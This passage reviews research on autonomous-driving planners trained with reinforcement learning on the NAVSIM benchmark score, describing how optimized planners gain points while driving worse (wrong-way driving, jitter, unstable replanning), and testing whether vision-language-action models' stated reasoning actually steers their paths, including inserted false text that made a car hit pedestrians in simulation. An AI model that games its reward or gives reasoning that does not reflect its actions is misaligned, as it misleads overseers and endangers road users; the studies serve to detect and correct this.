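Suppose a planner proposes four paths through a junction. Path A is safe and comfortable and covers 80% of the reference distance, so it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. Path B is equally safe but covers the full distance, and scores 1. Path C also covers the full distance but gets too close to the car ahead, so its TTC is 0 and its score is 7/12 = 0.583. Path D cuts the corner over the kerb and scores 0. A car that never moved would score 0.583, the same as C.

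The benchmark applies the formula to each scene and then averages the scores. As *S2Planner* (2026) warns, putting a planner's average NC, DAC and so on into the formula does not give its average score.

### From score to reward

ReCogDrive is a VLA that trains on this score. Its planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, first trained the planner by imitation. In the RL stage, it generated a group of G paths for each training scene, and the NAVSIM simulator gave each path a reward rᵢ equal to its PDMS. The training procedure then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

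Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This comparison is the core of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The four paths above have a mean reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.393, so their advantages Âᵢ are 0.74 for A, 0.95 for B, −0.11 for C and −1.59 for D. In simplified form, training minimizes

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ · log π(pathᵢ) + λ · L_imitation

where π(pathᵢ) is the probability that the planner generates path i. The first term makes A and B more likely and D much less likely. The second, with weight λ, discourages the planner from moving too far from its imitation-trained version.

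Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's PDMS from 0.868 to 0.896. The car stayed on the road in 97.8% of scenes, up from 95.1%, and its progress score rose from 0.811 to 0.835. The collision score hardly changed.

The advantages depend only on differences in score within the group, so if one path weaves and another is smooth but both score 1, the procedure doesn't favour either.

TOAD leaves the planner's weights unchanged and uses predicted scores to search for a better path while driving. It generates 64 variations, keeps the 8 with the highest predicted scores, generates new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) saves the paths on which its planner gets a perfect score in training and teaches the planner to imitate them alongside the human driver's path.

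### Scoring as well as a human

Vault reached a PDMS of 0.946, almost the same as the recorded human drivers' 0.948. Nearly all the points the humans lost were for progress, where they averaged 0.875. They had full marks for safety, so a planner can beat them only by going further in the same four seconds. Vault's progress score was 0.929, but it lost points elsewhere. In two of the six test scenes that Xing and colleagues illustrate, Vault planned to overtake on the right where the human had stayed behind the vehicle ahead. The extra distance raises the score whether or not the human had a good reason to wait.

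Aiming for the highest score can also make a planner less safe. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a planner that takes a target score as an input. Raising the target from 0.95 to 1.00 increased progress from 0.851 to 0.884, but the share of scenes with a safe time to collision fell from 95.6% to 92.6%, and the actual score fell from 0.903 to 0.896. Their explanation is that high-scoring paths often lie close to the safety limit, so a small error puts the car over it.

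Vault showed a similar effect when it was trained on a single perfect-score path per scene instead of the human driver's path. Progress rose from 0.918 to 0.930, but the time-to-collision component of the score fell from 95.9% to 94.7%.

### Three blind spots

Zhu and colleagues examined where information about driving gets lost between a planned path and its score. They found three such places.

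The benchmark checks whether the car drives against the traffic, but this check has zero weight in PDMS. *NAVSIM* states that the score also ignores traffic lights and stop signs. To test the effect of leaving out direction, Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of paths in 37 scenes. One path in each pair followed the route. The other had the same speed profile but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side and went the wrong way for an average of 8.80 metres. The mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019.

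The test used only pairs in which neither path caused a collision or left the road and the other parts of the score were nearly identical, so it does not measure how often wrong-way driving goes unpenalized. In busy traffic, wrong-way driving would often cause a collision and score 0. The missing penalty matters when the oncoming lane stays clear for four seconds.

Thresholds hide other differences between plans. Comfort is scored as either 0 or 1, and plans failed it in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%), so it almost never separates one planner from another. The second version of DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate paths, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of them tied for the best score. The average tie involved about 147 paths, some much more erratic than others. A graded comfort score would distinguish more of these paths, but when Zhu and colleagues tried three such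 scores, the second version kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the first.

The simulated controller removes further differences, because the benchmark scores the car's motion, not the plan. After RL, the smaller version of ReCogDrive planned much harder speed changes, with an average peak of 2.84 metres per second squared, up from 1.14. The peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

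### Before and after training on the score

The study also compared released planners before and after developers had optimized them for PDMS or a similar score. One of its measures is heading jitter:

J = Σᵢ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

θᵢ is the direction of the i-th segment of the path in radians. A steady bend has a jitter of zero, because the direction changes by the same amount each time. A path of eight segments that alternates between 0 and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) has a jitter of 1.2. Jitter can exaggerate the problem at low speed, because a tiny sideways movement changes the direction of a very short segment a lot.

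In the table, direction compliance is an average score. The score is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres against traffic within any one second, 0.5 if it travels 2 to 6 metres, and 0 if it travels farther. The last column gives the largest distance between the planned path and the simulated car in each scene, averaged over the scenes.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter | Distance from plan (m) |
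|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.575 → 0.893 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.583 → 0.982 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.584 → 1.240 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.609 → 0.564 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.743 → 0.745 |
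| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.708 → 0.716 |

ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by 0.042, but its direction compliance fell by 0.013 and its jitter more than tripled. The 8B version and DiffusionDrive showed the same pattern. The fall in direction compliance is small, equivalent to failing completely in about one more scene out of every 77, but driving into oncoming traffic is a serious fault.

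Qwen-Drive changed less. Its reward uses slightly different weights and includes a term for staying close to the human's path, which may have helped limit the change. The fall in its direction compliance and the gain in TOAD's score were both too small to rule out chance.

NoRD, a VLA that plans without writing out its reasoning, is the clearest counterexample. Its score rose the most, and its direction compliance and jitter also improved. It chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may limit how erratic its plans can become. It also started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

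NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although it planned to drive 0.16 metres per second more slowly. The benchmark counts progress as zero whenever a plan fails the collision or road check, so the score rose mainly because the share of plans that passed increased from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, progress was almost unchanged.

### Exploitation, neglect or harmless variation

When a planner's score rises but its driving gets worse in some respect, the planner may be exploiting the score: the bad behaviour itself earns points, as it did for the self-play policy that drove round the end of a stop line. The behaviour may instead earn nothing but persist through training because the reward doesn't discourage it. Or the plan may contain variation that looks bad but is harmless because the car's controller removes it.

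Jitter does not look like a way of exploiting the benchmark. If a planner earned points by weaving, smoothing its plans should lower its score. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans by replacing each interior position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% to 74% of the jitter but, with this controller, changed the score by only −0.003 on one set of scenes and +0.007 on another, both within the margin of error.

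The evidence on direction is more mixed. In the 42 matched pairs, driving the wrong way added almost nothing to the score, so ReCogDrive's decline in direction compliance could be neglect. TOAD's search suggests exploitation is also possible. When it picked the path with the highest predicted score, the official score rose by 0.008 after one round, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Entering the oncoming lane may sometimes help a car make progress or keep clear of other vehicles, which the score rewards. The search may also have found more wrong-way paths only because nothing excluded them.

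TOAD's actual driving rule penalises discomfort and moving far from the planner's original proposal. After ten rounds, it kept direction compliance at 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the highest-scoring candidate. In a version whose search objective included direction, compliance rose slightly on recorded scenes, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. That version also differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if leaving direction out caused the decline.

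### Driving the plan exactly

Whether jittery plans are harmless depends on how the car carries them out. Zhu and colleagues tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves and lets the planner replan every half second. They used 288 four-second scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. In one condition, the NAVSIM controller and car model carried out each plan, while in the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly where the plan put it.

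| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Every planner improved with the controller, so the gains from optimization held up under repeated replanning in hard scenes. With playback, both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive performed much worse after RL than before. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback, but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller. NoRD and TOAD improved under both conditions.

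The reversal came with replanning, not from a single bad plan. When Qwen-Drive had to keep its first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered its score after RL by only 0.005. In an earlier playback run with replanning, 82.6% of its plans after RL included slowing down over the next half second. But when that half second arrived, the new plan usually set a higher speed than the previous plan had, by 2.18 metres per second on average. The imitation-trained version revised its speed down by an average of 0.26 metres per second.

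In one scene from that run, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version reached roughly the same place after 12 seconds, at 3.25 metres per second, and stayed on the road. The controller weakens this cycle. In the main comparison, the average upward revision after RL was 2.17 metres per second with playback and 0.58 with the controller.

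The training method may have contributed to the reversal. PDMS scores one plan from a recorded starting point, so a planner trained on it with RL gets no practice with the situations its own plans lead to, which is the compounding-error problem described in Section 1. If this contributed, the reversal came partly from a lack of skill, though one that got worse as the planner trained on the score.

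Playback is unrealistic because a real car cannot follow every abrupt change in a plan. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller working well together is not a fault. They did not establish which feature of the plans caused the reversal. However, a real car's controller also differs from the one in NAVSIM, so a developer can't assume that a gain in PDMS will carry over to the car.

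### What the extended score repairs

NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC measures direction compliance. TLC is 0 if the car runs a red light. Outside junctions, LK is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from its lane centre for about two seconds. HC applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past and simulated future together, so a jolt at the start of the plan also counts. EC is 1 only if two consecutive plans lead to similar motion.

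The new terms close the gap in the direction test. Multiplying the score by direction compliance would have lowered the wrong-way paths' scores by an average of 0.797 relative to the paths they were paired with.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) also added a second stage to the test. After scoring the first plan, the benchmark gives the planner artificial camera images from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road. It scores the new plans too, giving more weight to starting positions near where the first plan ended, and multiplies the scores from the two stages. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for the one-stage score.

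This harder test removed most of the apparent gains. After RL, ReCogDrive-2B went from 0.278 to 0.270, ReCogDrive-8B from 0.263 to 0.255, and Qwen-Drive from 0.303 to 0.306. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. NoRD improved from 0.178 to 0.257. The first three planners stayed on the road more often, but their consecutive plans agreed much less. ReCogDrive-2B's score for this agreement (EC) fell from 0.764 to 0.329 on the original scenes.

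### What the extended score misses

Even with the added terms, a planner can raise its score while driving worse in some respects. When Zhu and colleagues applied EPDMS to the plans from the original test, without the second stage, ReCogDrive-2B still gained 0.019. Its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its direction compliance from 0.993 to 0.982, but improvements elsewhere outweighed these losses. The score still leaves out stop signs. Many different paths still tie for first place in 269 of the 450 scenes, compared with 274 under PDMS, because most parts of the score remain pass-or-fail and the benchmark still scores motion after the controller has smoothed it.

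EPDMS also does not penalise a planner for a fault that the human driver committed too, and instead sets that part of the score to 1 (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). This is sensible when the human briefly entered the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, or when the map is wrong. But if the human ran a red light, a planner that runs it too scores 1 for traffic-light compliance. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this filter could hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe.

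Published EPDMS figures can be hard to compare. Vault scored 0.883 with the original scoring program and 0.912 with a corrected one. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring rather than to better driving. Both figures come from a one-stage test on the older set of scenes, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage.

### Changing the reward instead

Developers can keep a benchmark for testing but train on a different reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a Waymo score based on paths rated by humans. The official score checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so a planner could stray between those times without losing points. It also uses only the rated path that gives the plan its best result, so a planner could learn to match the easiest one. The training reward checks the plan every second and combines all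 the rated paths, with weights that the planner cannot influence.

*DriveReward* (2026) supplements PDMS with a trained model's ratings of whether the car follows its navigation command and drives legally. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) first uses PDMS as the whole planning reward, then switches to a reward that favours plans ending near the human driver's position and gives no reward to plans that cause a collision with a road user or leave the road.

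*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the choice of reward matters. It reports closed-loop tests of the same planner trained with two different rewards. Rewarding the planned path produced the highest open-loop score but a closed-loop success rate of 78.1%, with collisions in 12.2% of drives. Rewarding execution raised the success rate to 94.4%, and adding an anchor to human motion raised it to 95.2%.

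## Does the model's stated reasoning determine its path?

A benchmark score shows how well a planned path turned out, but not why the model produced it. If a VLA's stated reason determined its path, a developer could tell from that reason whether the car stopped for a red light or only because the car ahead stopped. Whether it does depends partly on whether the model's design lets the text influence the path.

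### Three routes from text to path

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct link between stated reasoning and path. A single model produces both as one sequence of tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. The reasoning text comes first, followed by special tokens that stand for short pieces of movement. The model chooses each token based on everything before it, so the text is part of the input to every step of the path.

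Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses two networks. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes its inputs and outputs as one sequence

[images, past motion, reasoning, path]

in which each part depends on all the parts before it. A vision-language model writes the reasoning, typically a single sentence. A smaller network then generates the path, using the internal record that the first network stored while it processed the images, the past motion and the text. It starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten steps:

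a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 · v(a(t), o, r)

Here a(t) is the current draft of the path, o stands for the images and past motion, r is the reasoning, and v is the change that the network computes. Although r appears in the formula, training may produce a network whose output v hardly depends on r, because o often contains enough information to predict the path.

ORION connects its stated reasoning to the path more indirectly. Its language model answers three questions in turn, describing the scene, listing the important objects and giving a driving decision. The planner receives a planning token instead of these answers. This token is a list of numbers into which the model compresses its internal features, so the text can influence the path only by changing those numbers.

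In some designs, the model's stated reasoning cannot affect its path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left OmniDrive out of their experiments because it produces text and path in parallel, so editing the text cannot change the path. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA, warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) calls such a disconnect a "faithfulness gap".

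The way developers write the training text can make it hard to tell whether a model's stated reasoning determines its path. For Alpamayo, human annotators picked out possible causes from the two seconds of video before a decision, then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. A language model labelled most of the data using a similar procedure. The text therefore usually matches the path in the training data, but a model can learn to produce both from the images without using the text to choose the path.

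### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a model's text and path each respond correctly to a traffic light 95% of the time, and neither influences the other. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

An observer would see the words match the driving 90.5% of the time, although the words have no effect on it. The traffic light causes both, like the junction in Section 2 that made parked vans appear to cause braking.

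An intervention can separate the two explanations. The experimenter keeps the trained model, the images, the past motion and any random numbers the same, replaces the text r with a different text r′, and measures how far the path moves:

d = distance between path(o, r′) and path(o, r)

If replacing the stated reasoning never changes the planned path, the text has no influence on it. If the path does change, the experimenter still has to check whether the model responded to the new text's meaning or only to its unusual wording. They can compare the edit's effect with that of a paraphrase or scrambled text.

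The DriveMind study in Section 3 mostly compared separately trained models. Three other studies from 2026 edited the text of finished models instead.

### ORION's words match its driving but do not steer it

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, measured both whether a model's stated reasoning agrees with its planned path and whether the reasoning influences the path. It tested ORION, Alpamayo R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, in scenes with a single critical feature such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. Three large language models labelled whether each reasoning text implied speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down, and the study compared the label with the speed change in the planned path. Ambiguous text could receive two labels, and a match with either counted as agreement.

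By this measure ORION looked the most faithful. Its text and path agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the critical feature. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. Timing explains much of the Alpamayo models' low agreement. They braked early and were soon crawling, but their stated action was still to slow down.

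However, ORION's text was often inaccurate. In 50% to 72% of cases where a pedestrian stood or walked in the vehicle's lane, the text mentioned things that were not there, compared with 17% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models. Within 10 metres of a red light, the text gave the correct colour in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light. A manual check of 126 outputs found that 14% contradicted themselves.

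Nguyen and colleagues then replaced ORION's text while it drove along an empty street. An instruction to accelerate made the car brake more than usual, but none of their hand-written reasons for braking did. Next, they took a text written by ORION that did make it brake and inserted it at every step of a drive. They also tried the same words in random order, and a single word from the text repeated.

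| Inserted text | Steps in which the planned path got shorter | Average change in distance planned for 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

ORION's text affects its path, but not through its meaning. At many steps, changing the generic description of the scene altered the path, while changing the listed objects and the driving decision did not. An investigator trying to explain a manoeuvre would naturally read the objects and the decision, which mattered less. The high agreement between the text and the path must come mostly from both depending separately on the same images.

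CARLA is also where ORION's training data came from, so unfamiliar images cannot explain this result.

### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning

The same method produced a different result for Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty city street, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Each insertion changed the distance in the same direction on a second road. Re-inserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the insertion procedure itself did not cause these effects.

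Each change to a single plan is small, but the changes add up when the model drives. With the text about a car inserted at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 seconds and 20.1 metres after 5.9 seconds. With the text about a pedestrian, it was 14.9 metres behind by the end. Telling it to accelerate had no clear effect in this test.

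By a rough calculation, the closed loop amplifies the text's effect on braking about sixfold. Extra braking of about 0.2 metres per second squared would account for the 0.39-metre difference in a single plan, while falling 20.1 metres behind in 5.9 seconds takes about 1.2 metres per second squared. The copycat problem from Section 2 may explain part of this increase, because braking started by the text can then sustain itself.

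The model can also produce false text itself. On the second road, a quiet suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while generating text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. In the terms of Section 1, this is a lack of skill rather than a wrong objective, because the model misread the scene and the resulting text influenced its path.

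The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo 1.5 received partly to make its words and actions agree. But they also say that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and was trained on more data, so the comparison cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

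### A false "road is clear"

Images of an empty road are unlikely to contradict the text, so Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in the simulated road. They continuously inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Without the inserted text, the car stopped for the obstacle in every trial.

| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
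| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Four trials are too few to distinguish the two pedestrian positions, but the contrast with the stopped car is clear. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to visual salience, or how prominent the obstacle is in the camera images. In their account, a car that fills the lane outweighs the text, but a pedestrian takes up too little of the image to do so.

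The result shows a risk of faithful reasoning. If the text influences the path, a wrong sentence can make the car hit someone it would otherwise have stopped for. ORION's text often contains factual errors, but they have little effect on its path because ORION makes so little use of the text's meaning. For the same reason, the text is a poor explanation of the path.

The size of the danger in Alpamayo 1.5 is uncertain. The model was trained on real camera images, so it probably has more trouble recognizing what is in front of it in CARLA's computer graphics. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the strength of the effects as an upper bound. With real images, the false text might fail to override the sight of a pedestrian too.

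### Smaller edits on real recordings

Manalu and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested four models on recordings of real driving. They tested both Alpamayo models on 349 events from an NVIDIA dataset, in the format the models expect, and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language labels to nuScenes. They tested AutoVLA on both the NVIDIA and DriveLM datasets.

They used five kinds of edit. Two removed the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision by swapping in one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it ("nudge left" might become "nudge right"), or negating it with a fixed template, so that a reason to stop became a statement that the path was clear.

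Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so the study subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Each d is the ADE between the new path and the path from the unedited text. If rewriting the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing the original moves it by 0.3 metres, the changed meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved when they blanked all the camera images.

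The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision swapped | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
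| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA data | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This is consistent with the shuffled-word result, although the data and edits differed.

AutoVLA's result is more surprising because its reasoning text comes directly before the path tokens. The model evidently learned to rely on some text being there, but not much on the decision that the text expressed. Placing the text there makes it possible for the reasoning to determine the path, but how much the model uses the reasoning depends on training.

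Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had almost no effect, while all three changes of decision moved the path. The largest effect, from rewriting the decision, was

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 19%

of the effect of blanking the cameras. The other two were 18% and 14%. Alpamayo R1 reached 15% for the rewritten decision but only 2% to 3% for the others, so its response depended heavily on how the researchers made the edit.

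Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled. This seems fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but the edits differed in size across models. For the Alpamayo models, the decision edits covered all of the stated reasoning. For AutoVLA they covered only the block that justified the action, and for ORION only the justification that followed the recommended action. The unedited text could still support the original manoeuvre, which would make AutoVLA and ORION look less sensitive to the meaning of their reasoning than they are.

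For Alpamayo 1.5, it is harder to say whether 19% is weak. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, and a fraction of its effect can still matter on the road. The average also mixes very different decisions. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second braked at 2 metres per second squared in response to an instruction to stop, after 6.4 seconds it would be 39 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. If it nudged right instead of left within its lane, the two paths might differ by only a metre. An average effect of 0.639 metres could mean that the car followed the instruction fully in the second case or hardly at all in the first.

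A small response to false text isn't necessarily a fault. If the images show a pedestrian but the text is "the way is clear", a safe planner should follow the images. An ideal model would use its reasoning when it was correct and resist it when it conflicted with the scene. A test that inserts only false decisions cannot distinguish this model from one that ignores its text.

### Removing the stated cause from the scene

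Manalu and colleagues also changed the images rather than the text. When a driving model named an object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for its manoeuvre, they used an image-editing model to erase the object and its shadows and reflections from every relevant frame. The driving model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path. The edited scenes covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

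The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path did not always change to match the text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because a truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

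Manalu and colleagues report these mismatches as individual cases, which show that the text and the path can disagree but not how often they do. A changed path would not have proved that the text caused the change, because the edited images could have affected both directly.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

In another test, Manalu and colleagues left both the text and the images unchanged. For every scene in which a model generated a statement that it would move left or right, they checked which side the planned path ended on.

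| Model and data | Ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 | 46% |

At face value, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction predicts its path no better than chance. The typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

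But the side on which a path ends does not always show which manoeuvre the car made. *Alpamayo-R1* lists the driving decisions that its training text describes, and one of them is a nudge within the lane, a temporary shift to give an obstacle more room. Suppose a car nudges half a metre to the left while the road bends gently to the right. If the bend has radius R and the car travels a distance s, the road itself moves sideways by about

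s² / (2R)

At 10 metres per second, the car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, a road curving right with a radius of 500 metres shifts 4.1 metres to the right, and the car ends 3.6 metres to the right of where it was originally heading. The car did what its text stated, but the test counts this as a contradiction. Even on a straight road, a car that starts pointing one degree to the right of the lane appears to move 1.1 metres to the right over 64 metres.

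A nudge may also end before the plan does. If the car has returned to the centre of its lane by then, the side of the endpoint depends only on the road and the car's initial heading. Where these are unrelated to the nudge, a model that carried out every stated nudge would match 50% of the time. Chance variation over 155 scenes is about 4 percentage points, so 46% is close to the rate expected both from that model and from one whose text had nothing to do with its path.

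The test works better for turns at junctions, where the endpoint lies on the side of the turn. AutoVLA's gap of 7.06 metres suggests that most of its statements were about large manoeuvres like these. On the same NVIDIA data, AutoVLA stated a direction in 74 scenes, fewer than half as many as Alpamayo 1.5. The two models may therefore have described different kinds of movement.

Some of Alpamayo's mismatches are probably real, since Manalu and colleagues also found individual cases by inspection. Measuring movement relative to the lane would be a better way to count them. AutoVLA's 93% agreement between text and path doesn't show that the text influences the path, because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input and both can follow that instruction. In the same study, edits that changed the decision changed AutoVLA's path only a little.

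### Answering questions about causes

Reasoning that influences the path is useful as an explanation only if it identifies the right causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. It classed visible objects as active, dormant or distractors. At a junction, a green light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. A pedestrian standing beside the crossing is dormant because the car should act differently if the pedestrian stepped out. A parked car on the far shoulder is a distractor because it has no plausible influence.

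Cosmos-Reason 2, a general vision-language model from the family on which Alpamayo is built, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing scored 45.8%, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9%. ORION scored 57.3%, but language models that graded its explanations gave it the lowest marks for reasoning of any model.

A model can score below chance without having cause and effect backwards, because the benchmark counted any answer it could not parse as wrong. Alpamayo's developers had also trained it to explain its own driving in a fixed style. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between Alpamayo's explanations and its driving damaged its ability to answer other questions. They base this on three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them to test the idea.

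On average, the ten driving models did 6.8 percentage points better with active objects than with distractors, while the three general models did 6.5 points worse. Driving models thus more often treated an irrelevant but visible object as a cause. This looks like the causal confusion described in Section 2, but these results concern verbal answers, and a model may describe a parked car as important without steering or braking for it.

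Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned path. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. This shows that the two skills can develop separately, but not whether a given model uses its reasoning when it plans.

Chembu and colleagues tested that question more directly by describing a hypothetical change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing, and asking each model for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same in 34.0% and changed appropriately in only 16.8%. WiseAD did best, with appropriate changes in 48.7%. These figures partly measure whether a model can follow an unusual instruction, because the images still showed the original scene. In ordinary driving, a planner should not brake for a pedestrian who is described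 in text but absent from the scene.

### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

*CausalDriveBench* also includes a small experiment in which Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in a scene where the car was accelerating straight through a green light. They tried five different reasons. One was that a pedestrian was approaching the crossing, another was that the light had turned red and emergency braking was needed, and the other three were reasons to accelerate, turn left and turn right. The five planned paths were nearly identical, even when the researchers hid the images, the past motion or both.

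In another driving model, OpenREAD, by contrast, the inserted reasons had no visible effect on the path while the model had images, some effect when the images were hidden, and a clear effect when its past motion was hidden too. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's path generator never uses the reasoning.

That conclusion conflicts with the other two studies, which both found that changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text changes its path. Differences in how the studies measured the path explain part of the conflict. Chembu and colleagues judged the paths from plots of a single scene, where a change of 0.39 metres over two seconds would be hard to see. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over hundreds of plans, which can reveal small effects, and then let those effects build up while the car drove.

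Visual salience could also matter, since the images of an open junction and a green light may have outweighed the inserted reasons, as the stopped car did in CARLA. But neither explanation accounts for why the paths stayed similar when both the images and the past motion were hidden. Without those inputs, a model that uses its text at all should respond to it more strongly, as OpenREAD did. The inserted text may never have reached the stored record that Alpamayo's path generator uses. In the other two studies, different texts had different effects, which shows that the edits did influence the path.

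Unfamiliar images help explain why *VLADriveBench* found a stronger influence than the KAIST study. If the 0.39-metre effect at two seconds came from steady extra braking, it would grow to about 4 metres by 6.4 seconds. On familiar data, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the decision moved the end of the path by 1.6 to 2.1 metres, about half as much. The comparison is rough because their edits also included sideways manoeuvres, but it is consistent with CARLA exaggerating the text's influence.

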